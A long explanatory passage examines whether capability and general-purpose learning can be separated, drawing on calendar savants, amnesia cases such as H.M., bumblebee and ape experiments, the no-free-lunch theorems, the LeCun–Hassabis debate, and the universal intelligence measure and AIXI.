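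FC's examiners had reason to think he might not have simply learned a list by heart. They also asked him questions in reverse, such as which months of 2007 had a Monday the fifth (February, March and November). *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered* contends that calendar savants in general can work in both directions, listing the years in which March begins on a Friday as fast as they can give the weekday of 31 July 1914, after seeing only a limited number of calendars. If so, they have grasped the calendar's rules and can use them flexibly, but only on calendars.

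But those rules are fairly simple. There are only 14 different yearly calendars. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so each date moves on by one weekday a year, or by two when a leap day intervenes. Over 28 years these shifts usually add up to 35 days, or five weeks, and the calendar repeats. Skipped leap years such as 1900 break that cycle, but over 400 years the shifts add up to 497 days, or 71 weeks, and the whole pattern repeats.

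Ordinary people can learn calendar calculation quickly. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* describes an experiment in which researchers taught it to autistic people with savant skills, autistic people without them, and a control group. The controls reached about 75% accuracy after 35 minutes of training. The savants were no more accurate than the other groups, although the researchers allow that longer training might have revealed a difference.

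This makes savants weaker evidence than they first appear. They show that a person can be much better in one small domain than elsewhere. But calendar calculation is easier than it looks, so savants who can do it don't show that a person with little breadth can solve very hard problems. The skill also doesn't depend on having weaknesses elsewhere, since the mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway had it too. Calendar savants usually seem to differ from other people in having spent years preoccupied with calendars, which most people would find dull.

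### H.M.

Amnesia provides a much sharper separation, between capability and learning. The most famous case is H.M., a man whose severe epilepsy had stopped him working. In September 1953, when H.M. was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories of events. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the outcome in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957).

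H.M.'s IQ was 104 just before the operation and 112 in 1955, when extensive tests found nothing wrong with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. Yet he gave the date as March 1953, and just after a conversation in another room, he denied having spoken to anyone. He scored 67 on a standard memory scale, where the average is about 100, as it is for IQ.

Milner, Corkin and Teuber followed the amnesic patient H.M. for another decade and reported the results in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (1968). By 1962 his IQ had risen to 118, while his memory score had slipped to 64. They attributed the rise in IQ to fewer small seizures. He had once had as many as 12 in a two-hour test session. He was also better at seeing faces in patchy black-and-white patterns than all eight men his age in a control group.

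H.M.'s memory for facts and events was as bad as ever. After six months in a job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard, he could not say what the job was. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment in which he tried to learn the meanings of eight rare words, such as "quotidian". Healthy people needed about seven rounds of practice, but H.M. had not learned any of the words after 20. With enough repetition, though, he did learn a few things. He could draw the floor plan of the bungalow his family had moved to after the operation, and he knew that President Kennedy had been assassinated.

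Motor learning survived much better. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while watching his hand only in a mirror, which reverses the movements and is hard for anyone at first. Over three days he became faster and made fewer errors, but he did not remember having practised. He still had the skill when tested almost a year later.

He could also adapt from moment to moment. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and has to work out which rule applies from being told "right" or "wrong". Whenever the examiner changes the rule, without saying so, the person has to work it out again. H.M. completed all six stages in 1962. He made unusually few mistakes from sticking to an old rule, perhaps because he forgot each rule soon after it stopped working. When he finished, he thought he had used the same rule throughout.

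So H.M. could use new information while he held it in mind, but he had lost most of his ability to keep it. His ability to reason survived the loss of much of his general-purpose learning. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ at age 71–72 as 112, more than forty years after the operation. The same research reports subtle deficits in his language, although other researchers doubt that the operation caused them.

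Some capability may fade, however, without new learning to maintain it. Duff and colleagues describe amnesic patients who could name only about half as many features of common things, such as a shirt, as healthy people. Standard vocabulary tests don't detect this loss because they measure only whether someone knows a word, not how much the person knows about the thing it names.

H.M. had also had 27 years of ordinary learning before the operation. He had gone to school, held jobs and acquired the language and habits of thought that his IQ tests drew on. His case shows that an adult can lose much of the ability to learn and remain capable, but it doesn't show whether capability could develop without any learning.

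### Growing up with amnesia

Studies of children with similar damage come closer to testing that. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three such children in *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (1997). One had been injured at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. All three had severe amnesia for everyday events, but they went to mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were low average to average. In *Dissociations in Cognitive Memory* (2001), Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and Mishkin reported 11 patients whose cases contradicted some researchers' expectation that such early damage would cause general intellectual disability.

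A man called Jon is the best-studied case. He was born at 26 weeks, and his hippocampi are about half the normal size. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* gives his IQ as 114. In *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) report that he once had to climb 171 steps out of an underground station because the lift was broken. When he reached their laboratory, he said he had taken the lift, and when they asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He remembered what he usually did but not the climb. *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* describes another patient, KA, whose brain was short of oxygen at birth.

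| Patient | IQ | Memory score |
|---|---|---|
| H.M., 1955 | 112 | 67 |
| H.M., 1962 | 118 | 64 |
| KA | 97 | 53 |
| 18 people with developmental amnesia, average | 95 | 61 |

Researchers disagree about how people like Jon come to know so much. When Jon was taught new facts, he could recall only half of them after six rounds of practice, while university students needed three rounds to recall them reliably. Twelve weeks later he remembered nearly as many as the students did, because they had forgotten so much. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* (Pauly-Takacs and Moulin, 2025) reports a similar result for CJ, a boy who became amnesic after treatment for brain tumours at 11. He needed much more practice than his younger sister to learn what 12 abbreviations stood for, but five years later he still knew nine of them and she knew three. He had almost no idea where he had learned them, and claimed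 to know "NCP" (National Car Parks) from going to the car park. This evidence is limited, because CJ was compared with only one person and could have come across some of the abbreviations elsewhere in those five years.

Duff and colleagues conclude from the slow learning that the hippocampus is necessary for learning facts normally as well as for remembering events. They say that nobody has yet produced a replicable example of fully normal fact learning in someone with amnesia. Their conclusion is compatible with what the children achieved. School and daily life repeat the important things for years, so a slow learner who forgets little can end up knowing as much as a fast one.

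These cases show that someone who learns many things very inefficiently can still develop ordinary capability. On Chollet's definition, which divides by experience, Jon would be a poor learner of facts, yet he became a capable adult. The disease took away a fast way of learning, but he still learned by a slower one, and none of these patients became capable without learning.

### Is there a double dissociation?

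Elward and Vargha-Khadem report what they call a single dissociation in their patients, in which one ability fails and another survives. This pattern can mislead, because it can arise even when both abilities depend on the same mental resource. An injury might reduce that resource, and the patient would then fail whichever test demanded more of it. Similarly, a car that is low on fuel can get to the shops but not to the coast, though both trips use fuel from the same tank.

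A patient who passes one test but fails another may just have too little of a resource that both tests need, if the failed test needs more of it. To rule this out, researchers look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation, which is strong evidence that the tests depend on at least partly different mechanisms. A shortage of one shared resource couldn't explain both patterns, because it would only cause patients to fail the more demanding test while passing the other.

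Milner and colleagues found that brain damage can impair card sorting and memory for faces separately. They compared H.M. with K.M., a man who had lost the front part of both frontal lobes. K.M. did badly at card sorting because he kept using rules that no longer worked, but he made only one mistake when picking out the 12 faces he had seen 90 seconds earlier from a set of 25. H.M. and two other amnesic patients sorted the cards flexibly but did badly on the faces.

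This separates card sorting from memory for faces, but not capability from general-purpose learning. K.M. failed a test of adapting to feedback, which is a kind of learning, and remembering faces for a minute and a half is a very small part of the ability to learn. A double dissociation of capability and learning would require someone who could solve only easy problems but learned many kinds of new things as well as other people do. No savant described here fits, because savants show their skill in a single domain and the calendar-training experiment found no special talent for learning in them.

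H.M. and the developmental cases therefore show only a single dissociation, though a very large one. H.M.'s two scores in 1962 were 54 points apart, so a shortage of some shared resource could explain the gap only if it ruined his memory and still left his reasoning above average. The opposite case, good memory with poor reasoning, may be hard to find mainly because learning most things involves understanding them, rather than because of how the brain works. Someone who cannot follow fractions will not get far with algebra, however good her memory is.

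## Do the two come apart in other animals?

The patients and savants include no one who learned widely but could solve only easy problems. Animals are the obvious place to look for such a case. The proponent of the July 2022 thesis thinks most animals, especially insects, are like this, but judges their generality by the size of the world they live in. A fairer test would be what they can learn.

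### Unlimited associative learning

A dog that learns that a rattling lead means a walk has learned an association. Even sea slugs can form associations, though probably only a limited range of them. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study how consciousness evolved, call the open-ended version "unlimited associative learning". Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five abilities that an animal needs for it. Take a hen that gets grain from a red bowl with a striped rim:

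- She can learn about a compound of features, so that she comes to this bowl and ignores plain red bowls and striped blue ones.
- The compound can be new to her, with no reflex or past reward attached to it.
- She can build chains. Once the bowl means grain, a whistle that comes before the bowl can mean grain too, and a footstep can come to predict the whistle.
- She can learn across a gap in time, even if the whistle stops well before the bowl appears.
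- She can quickly revise what she has learned, and will avoid the bowl if the grain starts to make her ill.

"Unlimited" means that the hen could form more different associations than any hen would live long enough to form, not that she can learn anything at all. Ginsburg and Jablonka offer this kind of learning as a marker of minimal consciousness, but the five abilities are a usable test of learning whether or not that proposal is right. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, call this learning "domain-general" and add that the animal can build on what it has learned by generalising from it or transferring it to a new case.

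This comes close to general-purpose learning. It also doesn't depend on capability, because a goldfish could pass the test without solving anything hard. But an animal can only pass or fail, so if a goldfish and a chimpanzee both pass, the test can't show which is more general.

Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish have all shown the main components, but in separate experiments. As of 2020, Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that required an animal to combine them, for example by learning a chain of compound cues with gaps between them. The evidence for honeybees and fruit flies is less complete. They can learn new compound patterns by sight and chains of associations by smell, but these two abilities might depend on separate mechanisms, each too limited to count.

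Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that the full set of abilities is found in most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They think that sea slugs, segmented worms and nematodes lack the full set, but admit that biologists have studied few species in some of these groups. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that most animals are general. They attribute the full set to members of only three of the thirty or so animal phyla, and not to nematodes, which outnumber all other animals combined.

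### Bumblebees with strings and balls

The best evidence about insects comes from giving bumblebees tasks they would not meet in nature. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) taught bees that blue artificial flowers held sugar water. They then put the flowers under a small transparent table and attached a string to each, which a bee could pull to bring the flower within reach.

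None of 291 untrained bees managed this in their first five-minute attempt. They tried to reach the flowers through the tabletop. Two of the 25 bees given a second attempt succeeded, both after moving the string by accident. Training in small steps worked better, though it took about five hours per bee and only 23 of 40 bees completed it.

Watching another bee also helped. After seeing a trained bee pull the string ten times, 15 of 25 bees solved the task at their next attempt. The researchers also put one trained bee into each of three colonies and let the foragers work in pairs. Within 150 paired visits per colony, 54 of the 104 foragers had learned to pull the string. In three colonies without a trained bee, none of more than 160 foragers did. In one colony, the skill continued to spread after the trained bee died.

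The bees' learning was fairly shallow. When Alem and colleagues coiled the string so that the first tugs didn't move the flower, all 27 bees that had watched a demonstration failed. The researchers conclude that watching had taught the bees where to go and drawn their attention to the string, and that they then discovered pulling by trial and error as the flower moved closer. Macaques and wolves have solved coiled-string tasks. Three of eight highly practised bees also succeeded, but they may have been repeating a routine.

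Some birds known for cleverness do no better than bees on a related problem, choosing a connected string over a broken one. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* reports that bees need experience before they prefer the connected string, and that they choose by matching what they see to a remembered image. It also reports that New Caledonian crows, which are famous for using tools, had no significant preference for the connected string when they got little feedback from pulling.

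Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, gave bees a different task. The bees first learned where a small ball had to be for them to get sugar water, which was the centre of a platform. The researchers then moved the ball away, and the bees had to roll it back. Los Angeles Times' *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017) gives the results for three groups:

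| What the bees had seen beforehand | Successful trials | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A trained bee rolling the ball | 99% | 47 seconds |
| The ball moving by itself, pulled by a hidden magnet | 78% | 84 seconds |
| The ball already in the centre | 34% | 96 seconds |

The trained bee always rolled the farthest of three balls, because the researchers had glued down the other two. In the test all three were loose, and the bees that had watched usually chose the nearest one, although it was black and the trained bee's had been yellow. They had learned that a ball had to get to the centre and had not just copied a route, which is more than the bees learned from watching the string.

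One reason for caution is that only ten bees watched the live demonstration, as Milius (2017) reports in *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*. She also quotes the bumblebee researcher Dave Goulson, who pointed out that bees already drag nest material, and occasionally grubs, while walking backwards, much as they moved the ball. The task also can't have been very hard for a bee, since those that had not seen the ball move succeeded about a third of the time.

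How well bees generalise also depends on which colours they were trained on. Chow, Lehtonen and colleagues (2022), in *Prior associations affect bumblebees' generalization performance in a tool-selection task*, trained bees to roll a ball to a goal of the same colour and then tested them with a new colour. Bees trained on blue and yellow did very well with orange-red, but those trained on yellow and orange-red failed with blue. A bee that understood "same colour" should have passed whichever colours it was trained on.

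Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles because they respond to a few features that reliably identified females until people began discarding bottles. This shows a fixed response in mating, but it doesn't show that the same beetles can't learn about food. The evidence from bumblebees doesn't show that they can, since there are about a million named species of insect, and the behavioural ecologist James Nieh told the Los Angeles Times that even honeybees might lack the ability seen in bumblebees.

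Among insects, bumblebees are the best evidence for the 2022 thesis, because they can learn skills evolution did not prepare them for but fail when the string is coiled. Still, their general-purpose learning is modest, and the proponent's description of insects as "highly general" goes well beyond the evidence.

The thesis does better among vertebrates. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, review the evidence for the psychologist Euan Macphail's "null hypothesis" that the cognitive capacities of non-human vertebrates do not differ in kind or in amount. They accept that the capacities do not differ in kind. They argue that when one species seems to lack an ability that another has, the experimenters have usually failed to allow for context, such as how they presented the task. This agrees with the view that a fish and a monkey are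 about equally general. But Colombo and Scarf also think that species differ in how much an experimenter has to allow for context. This looks like a difference in generality, because an animal that learns a rule under almost any conditions is a more general learner than one that needs exactly the right display.

### Do animals have a g factor?

In some animal species, as in people, individuals that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report evidence of this pattern in pigeons and note that mice and some other birds show it too. According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a paper about a wild bird, a general factor explains between 30% and 60% of the variation in scores in several recent animal studies. That is close to the range for people.

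These percentages are less impressive than they sound. If an animal takes k tests and every pair of tests correlates at r, the largest shared component explains this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tests, the first component's share of the variance is 20% even if the correlations are all zero. A share of 30% requires correlations of only about 0.13, while 60% requires 0.5. Small samples inflate the share further, and in a study of 20 animals, chance alone would typically raise it to about a third for five unrelated tests. In the meta-analysis *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) warn that methods which compress many scores into a few components can give spurious results if misapplied. They prefer to analyse the separate abilities directly.

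A real correlation could also come from a narrower ability than general intelligence. If every test in a set relies on learning which cue goes with food, animals that are good at that will do well on all of them.

Researchers disagree about what such a factor would mean. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) treats general intelligence as an evolutionary puzzle and favours culture as the explanation. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) replies that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait of any animal's mind, so it can't reveal whether the mind works by general or specialised processes. For example, if some mice in a colony have parasites that make them sluggish, they will do worse on every test, and a general factor will appear even if each test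 uses a separate part of the brain.

In *Domains of generality*, Buskell (2017) objects that Burkart and colleagues' article uses "general intelligence" for several ideas that are not equivalent, and that they need to settle on one before anybody can judge whether culture explains it. For instance, a factor shared by test scores is different from a flexible ability to solve new problems, and the two might have different origins. Octopuses are also hard to explain through culture. They live short, mostly solitary lives, yet Ginsburg and Jablonka count them among the animals capable of open-ended learning.

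One result in the wild-bird paper bears more directly on the proponent's inference that natural selection works against narrow specialists. In this species, birds with better general performance tended to have fewer chicks survive to leave the nest. One correlation in one species can't show that selection works against general ability, but it is a reason not to assume that selection always favours it.

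### Toddlers and apes

The 2022 thesis depends most on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If they are about equally general and humans are just more capable, humans should do better at most things. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested a similar prediction, that if humans simply have more general intelligence, they should lead by about the same margin in every area.

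They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could already talk but were years away from school. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

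| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Tracking a reward as its location changes | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
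| Gesturing to show where a reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children and chimpanzees scored about the same on physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high as either ape species on social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others and communicating with them, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Burkart and colleagues favour a hypothesis with the same name, but they use it to explain general intelligence, whereas Herrmann and colleagues present theirs as an alternative to general intelligence.

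The tie on physical tasks is partly due to how the tasks were averaged. Using the stick was a single trial for each participant but counted as a full task, and the children did very badly at it. On the other nine physical tasks, the children averaged 73% and the chimpanzees 68%. The children did better on all of the other three tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts, which would be a more general ability than skill at dealing with people.

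The children's lead on social tasks also depends heavily on copying a demonstrated solution, which made up a third of the social score and which chimpanzees hardly did at all. The demonstrator was a human, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that the demonstrator's species made much difference. They also found the apes bolder than the children around new people and objects, so shyness probably didn't hold the apes back. Scores for copying are hard to compare across experiments. For example, 60% of bumblebees pulled the string after watching another bee, but this doesn't show that bees learn from others better than chimpanzees do.

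Age is a bigger complication. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers tied on physical tasks with much older apes. A child who matches these chimpanzees at two and a half will be far ahead of them by the time she is ten. But by then she will have learned to count, read and use tools from other people, and a test could not easily separate the effect of a better brain from that of better teaching.

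### Capability, generality or culture?

The toddlers' results fit poorly with the idea that humans differ from chimpanzees only in capability. At that age, they solved physical problems about as well as the apes did but were far better at learning from a demonstration. If anything, this is the reverse of what the 2022 thesis implies, because the two groups had similar capability but differed in one way of acquiring new competence.

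A second possibility is that human brains reached a new level of generality, as the LessWrong wiki's account of humans and chimpanzees suggests. The children's success with hidden causes gives this some support, because an animal that can reason about what it can't see should cope with more kinds of situation than one that only associates visible things. But the children did only modestly better on those tasks, and chimpanzees did better on some other physical tasks.

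The third possibility is that people are fairly ordinary learners who inherit a great deal from their culture. Herrmann and colleagues think that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. The toddlers were no better with quantities than the apes, which suggests that much of human mathematics comes from teaching. Cultural inheritance would also explain why early humans achieved so little even though they had modern brains.

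Learning from others can't be the whole explanation, because bees do it too. Some researchers have argued that only humans can learn from others what they could not have worked out alone. The bees that watched string-pulling and ball-rolling don't refute this, since a few bees managed those tasks without a demonstration. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* describes a stronger test, using a puzzle box that had to be opened in two steps. Bees learned from others how to open it, but did not work it out for themselves.

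Human culture is distinctive because it accumulates improvements. In the string-pulling colonies, the skill passed through as many as four successive sets of learners unchanged. In the ball-rolling experiment, bees improved on what they had seen, but only by taking a shortcut. Neither experiment produced a series of improvements that built on one another, as sails, compasses and charts did in seafaring.

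Culture probably accounts for a large part of the difference between humans and other animals, though these experiments can't measure how large. It also makes the second and third possibilities hard to separate. Listening to a teacher is one way to gain observations to learn from, so how general a person is depends partly on the people around them. Someone who lives among other people can learn about almost anything that another person has mastered, but might learn little more than an ape if left alone from birth.

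This is why the proponent of the 2022 thesis concedes that culture may count against it. The proponent sees evolution as a slow kind of learning in which only a species' genes adapt. Brains added a second kind, which lets an individual adapt within its lifetime, and culture added a third, which lets a group keep knowledge after the members who learned it die. If brains made animals more general, then by the same reasoning culture should have made humans more general too.

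In the proponent's view, cumulative culture also requires language and high intelligence, so a weak agent couldn't reach this level of generality. Simple traditions can spread among bees without much intelligence, but this doesn't show that traditions can accumulate without it. Humans are the only clear example of a species with large-scale cumulative culture, and they have both language and high intelligence, so comparing species can't show which of the two was necessary.

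## Does theory say that one requires the other?

A theorem applies to every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents nobody has built, whereas comparisons between species cover only minds that evolved. One famous family of theorems seems to rule out general agents. A more recent theorem implies that agents which are general in a certain way must know a great deal about their world.

### No free lunch

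In their basic form, the no-free-lunch theorems show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods for learning from examples, or for searching for solutions, do equally well on average. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version for classifying items. On average, any method correctly classifies half of the items it has not seen when there are two classes, and a tenth when there are ten, which is no better than guessing.

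A four-day weather record shows why. Each day is wet or dry, so there are 16 possible records. A forecaster sees the first three days and predicts the fourth. The copycat predicts whatever weather was more common in the first three days, and the contrarian predicts the opposite. If the first three days were dry, the fourth could still be dry or wet, which leaves two possible records. The copycat is right about one and the contrarian about the other. The same is true of all eight ways the first three days can go, so each forecaster is right about 8 of the 16 records. A longer record wouldn't change this. After 1,000 dry days, the next day could still be dry or wet, and each forecaster would be right about one of those two records.

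These theorems, which people often cite as proof that no general-purpose learner can exist, depend on the assumption that every record is equally likely. That amounts to assuming that the past is no evidence about the future. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the sky would then be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even after 1,000 years of blue.

In a world with some structure, the learners no longer perform equally well. Suppose the all-wet and all-dry records are each five times as likely as any of the other 14. The copycat is then right 67% of the time and the contrarian 33%. The copycat does better, without being given any information about weather, because its rule suits a world in which things tend to stay the same.

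The theorems' uniform average also gives most of its weight to noise. Of all possible records of 1,000 wet and dry days, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten binary digits shorter than a plain list of the days. The rest have almost no pattern to find, so failing to learn them doesn't show that a learner is poor. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that ignoring structure makes all general learning look futile, contrary to our experience.

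Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform average with one that gives more weight to problems that a short computer program can generate. They prove that some learner then does better than chance, though they call this result "extremely weak" because it doesn't show how much better. They also note that some other uneven weightings would leave all learners tied.

Even a learner with the right preference for simplicity needs varied examples. Lattimore and Hutter describe 16 items, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, each correctly labelled by its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight items sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining items. The learner would probably have found the real rule from a random selection of items.

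The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that beats all others at every conceivable problem, but not one that does well at most problems in a world like ours. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the practical relevance of a related theorem depends on how real problems are distributed and how well a learner's built-in preferences match them.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the meaning of "general"

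In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued publicly about the same issue. Yann LeCun, Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he argued that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the many problems they are unable to grasp.

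Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he thought a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought human brains and today's large AI models are approximately such systems.

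Hassabis's argument has the same weakness as Ruthenis's comparison with Turing-completeness. A system that can run any program may still be unable to find the right one from experience, as Friedberg's learner was.

LeCun's argument about unimaginable problems is no stronger. There are 2^1,024 rules (a 309-digit number) for turning ten yes/no facts into a yes/no answer, and people will never think of more than a tiny fraction of them. But nearly all of them are patternless lists of 1,024 answers that any agent would have to memorise. Failing at these doesn't make humans specialists, because every other learner fails at them too.

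LeCun's example of chess is better, because chess has plenty of structure. He said people play it badly compared with computers because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis answered that it was amazing that people could invent chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. In the terms used here, the example shows that human capability at chess is limited, but not that chess lies outside human breadth, since millions of people have learned to play it reasonably well.

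LeCun and three co-authors set out his position at more length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already do tasks or be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks are all possible ones, all that humans can do, or only the important ones. They reject the goal of doing everything and propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system would have this if it could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns.

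The definition Goldfeder and colleagues give describes a demanding form of general-purpose learning. They acknowledge that it is close to Chollet's, but object to calling it general. They also say that humans can adapt only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. But people can learn chess and calculus, which they did not evolve to do, so the range must include much that evolution did not prepare them for.

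Their use of the no-free-lunch theorems is harder to defend. They cite the theorems against definitions that cover every computable task, then try to avoid the same problem by basing their own proposal on learning tasks rather than doing them. But the theorems are about learning, and they show that no system learns faster than another when averaged over all possible problems. Their proposal avoids this result because it is restricted to tasks that are useful or that people can do, and the same restriction would save the idea of a general agent.

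The dispute is therefore partly about two different things. One is competence at every possible task, which no finite agent can have and neither side claims that people have. The other is the ability to learn a wide range of new tasks. That ability is a matter of degree, and the two sides disagree about whether the human range is wide enough to be called "general".

### Universal intelligence

Hassabis's contrast between general and universal intelligence recalls a formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to capture an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they took "wide range" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward in each is limited. Their formula is

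universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

Here μ is an environment, and V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum runs over all the environments.

Each extra digit of complexity halves an environment's weight. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because giving infinitely many environments the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple environments for much the same reason that scientists prefer simple hypotheses.

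The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn in order to do well in many of them. The formula therefore measures learning, breadth and capability together, and the result is a single number that can't show which of them produced it. Suppose there were only five environments, and two agents earned these rewards:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
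|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| E | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.25** | **0.25** |

The specialist, which is perfect in one of the five environments and useless in the others, has the same universal intelligence as the all-rounder, which is mediocre in all five.

The weights also mean that hard problems have little effect on the score. An environment with 20 more digits of complexity than another counts about a millionth as much, so an agent could fail at nearly everything difficult and barely lower its score. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes this criticism, along with the complaint that the measure relies on these weights instead of an actual measure of difficulty. A short program can produce a very hard environment. For example,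 the rules of Go are brief, but the game is hard to play well.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and a chess program might look universally intelligent. For very complex environments, the choice of language changes the program's length by only a small proportion, but these environments hardly affect the score.

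Like Chollet's formula, universal intelligence depends on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) concedes that the definition can't be used directly on real agents. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests that it still works as a measure if the environments are limited to a smaller set. This makes testing easier, but a high score then shows breadth only within that set.

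### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent that would get the highest score. He called it AIXI. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) explains it as a combination of two older theories, Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction and the standard theory of rational choice. At each step, AIXI would do the following:

1. Consider every program that might be generating what it observes.
2. Discard the programs that conflict with anything it has seen so far.
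3. Weight the remaining programs by simplicity, so that each extra digit of length halves a program's weight.
4. Work out how much future reward each available action would lead to under each program, assuming the best choices afterwards.
5. Take the action with the highest weighted average.

AIXI is general by design, because nothing in its procedure refers to chess, food or any other particular subject. It would start with a preference for simple explanations and no knowledge of its surroundings, and would become extremely capable once it had observed enough. Its ability to learn would therefore come before its competence.

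Even AIXI would not do well everywhere. Suppose an environment begins with two identical doors, one of which ends all future reward. No agent could know which to choose, so AIXI would choose wrong half the time, and a less intelligent agent that happened to choose right would then beat it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AIXI's score is the highest only if AIXI and the measure use the same programming language.

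The main objection is that AIXI can't exist, because step 1 involves infinitely many programs and no computation can finish it. Researchers have run only scaled-down approximations. AIXI shows that perfect generality and very high capability are compatible when computation is unlimited. It doesn't show that generality requires capability in real agents, which all have limited time and memory.

### Goertzel's separate measure

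Goertzel thought that Legg and Hutter's definition was too far from real minds, which combine some universality with some specialisation. In a 2010 paper, he adapted it into "pragmatic general intelligence", along with a version that accounts for efficiency. He then added a separate measure of how general a system is, "intellectual breadth", so that a system's strength and the range of situations it copes with would no longer be combined in one number.

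Entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, can make such a separation. The specialist and the all-rounder have equal scores, but their entropies differ because their breadth does. All of the specialist's universal intelligence comes from environment A, so its entropy is 0. Half of the all-rounder's comes from A and an eighth from each of the other four, so its entropy is 2 bits, the same as an even spread over four environments.

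Entropy also lets breadth and capability vary separately. If the all-rounder earned 0.01 everywhere instead of 0.5, its universal intelligence would fall to 0.005, but its entropy would still be 2 bits. An agent can therefore be arbitrarily broad by this measure and almost incompetent. But the measure depends on how someone divides the world into environments. Splitting environment A into two slightly different versions would raise the all-rounder's entropy without any change in the agent.

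### Must a general agent have a world model?

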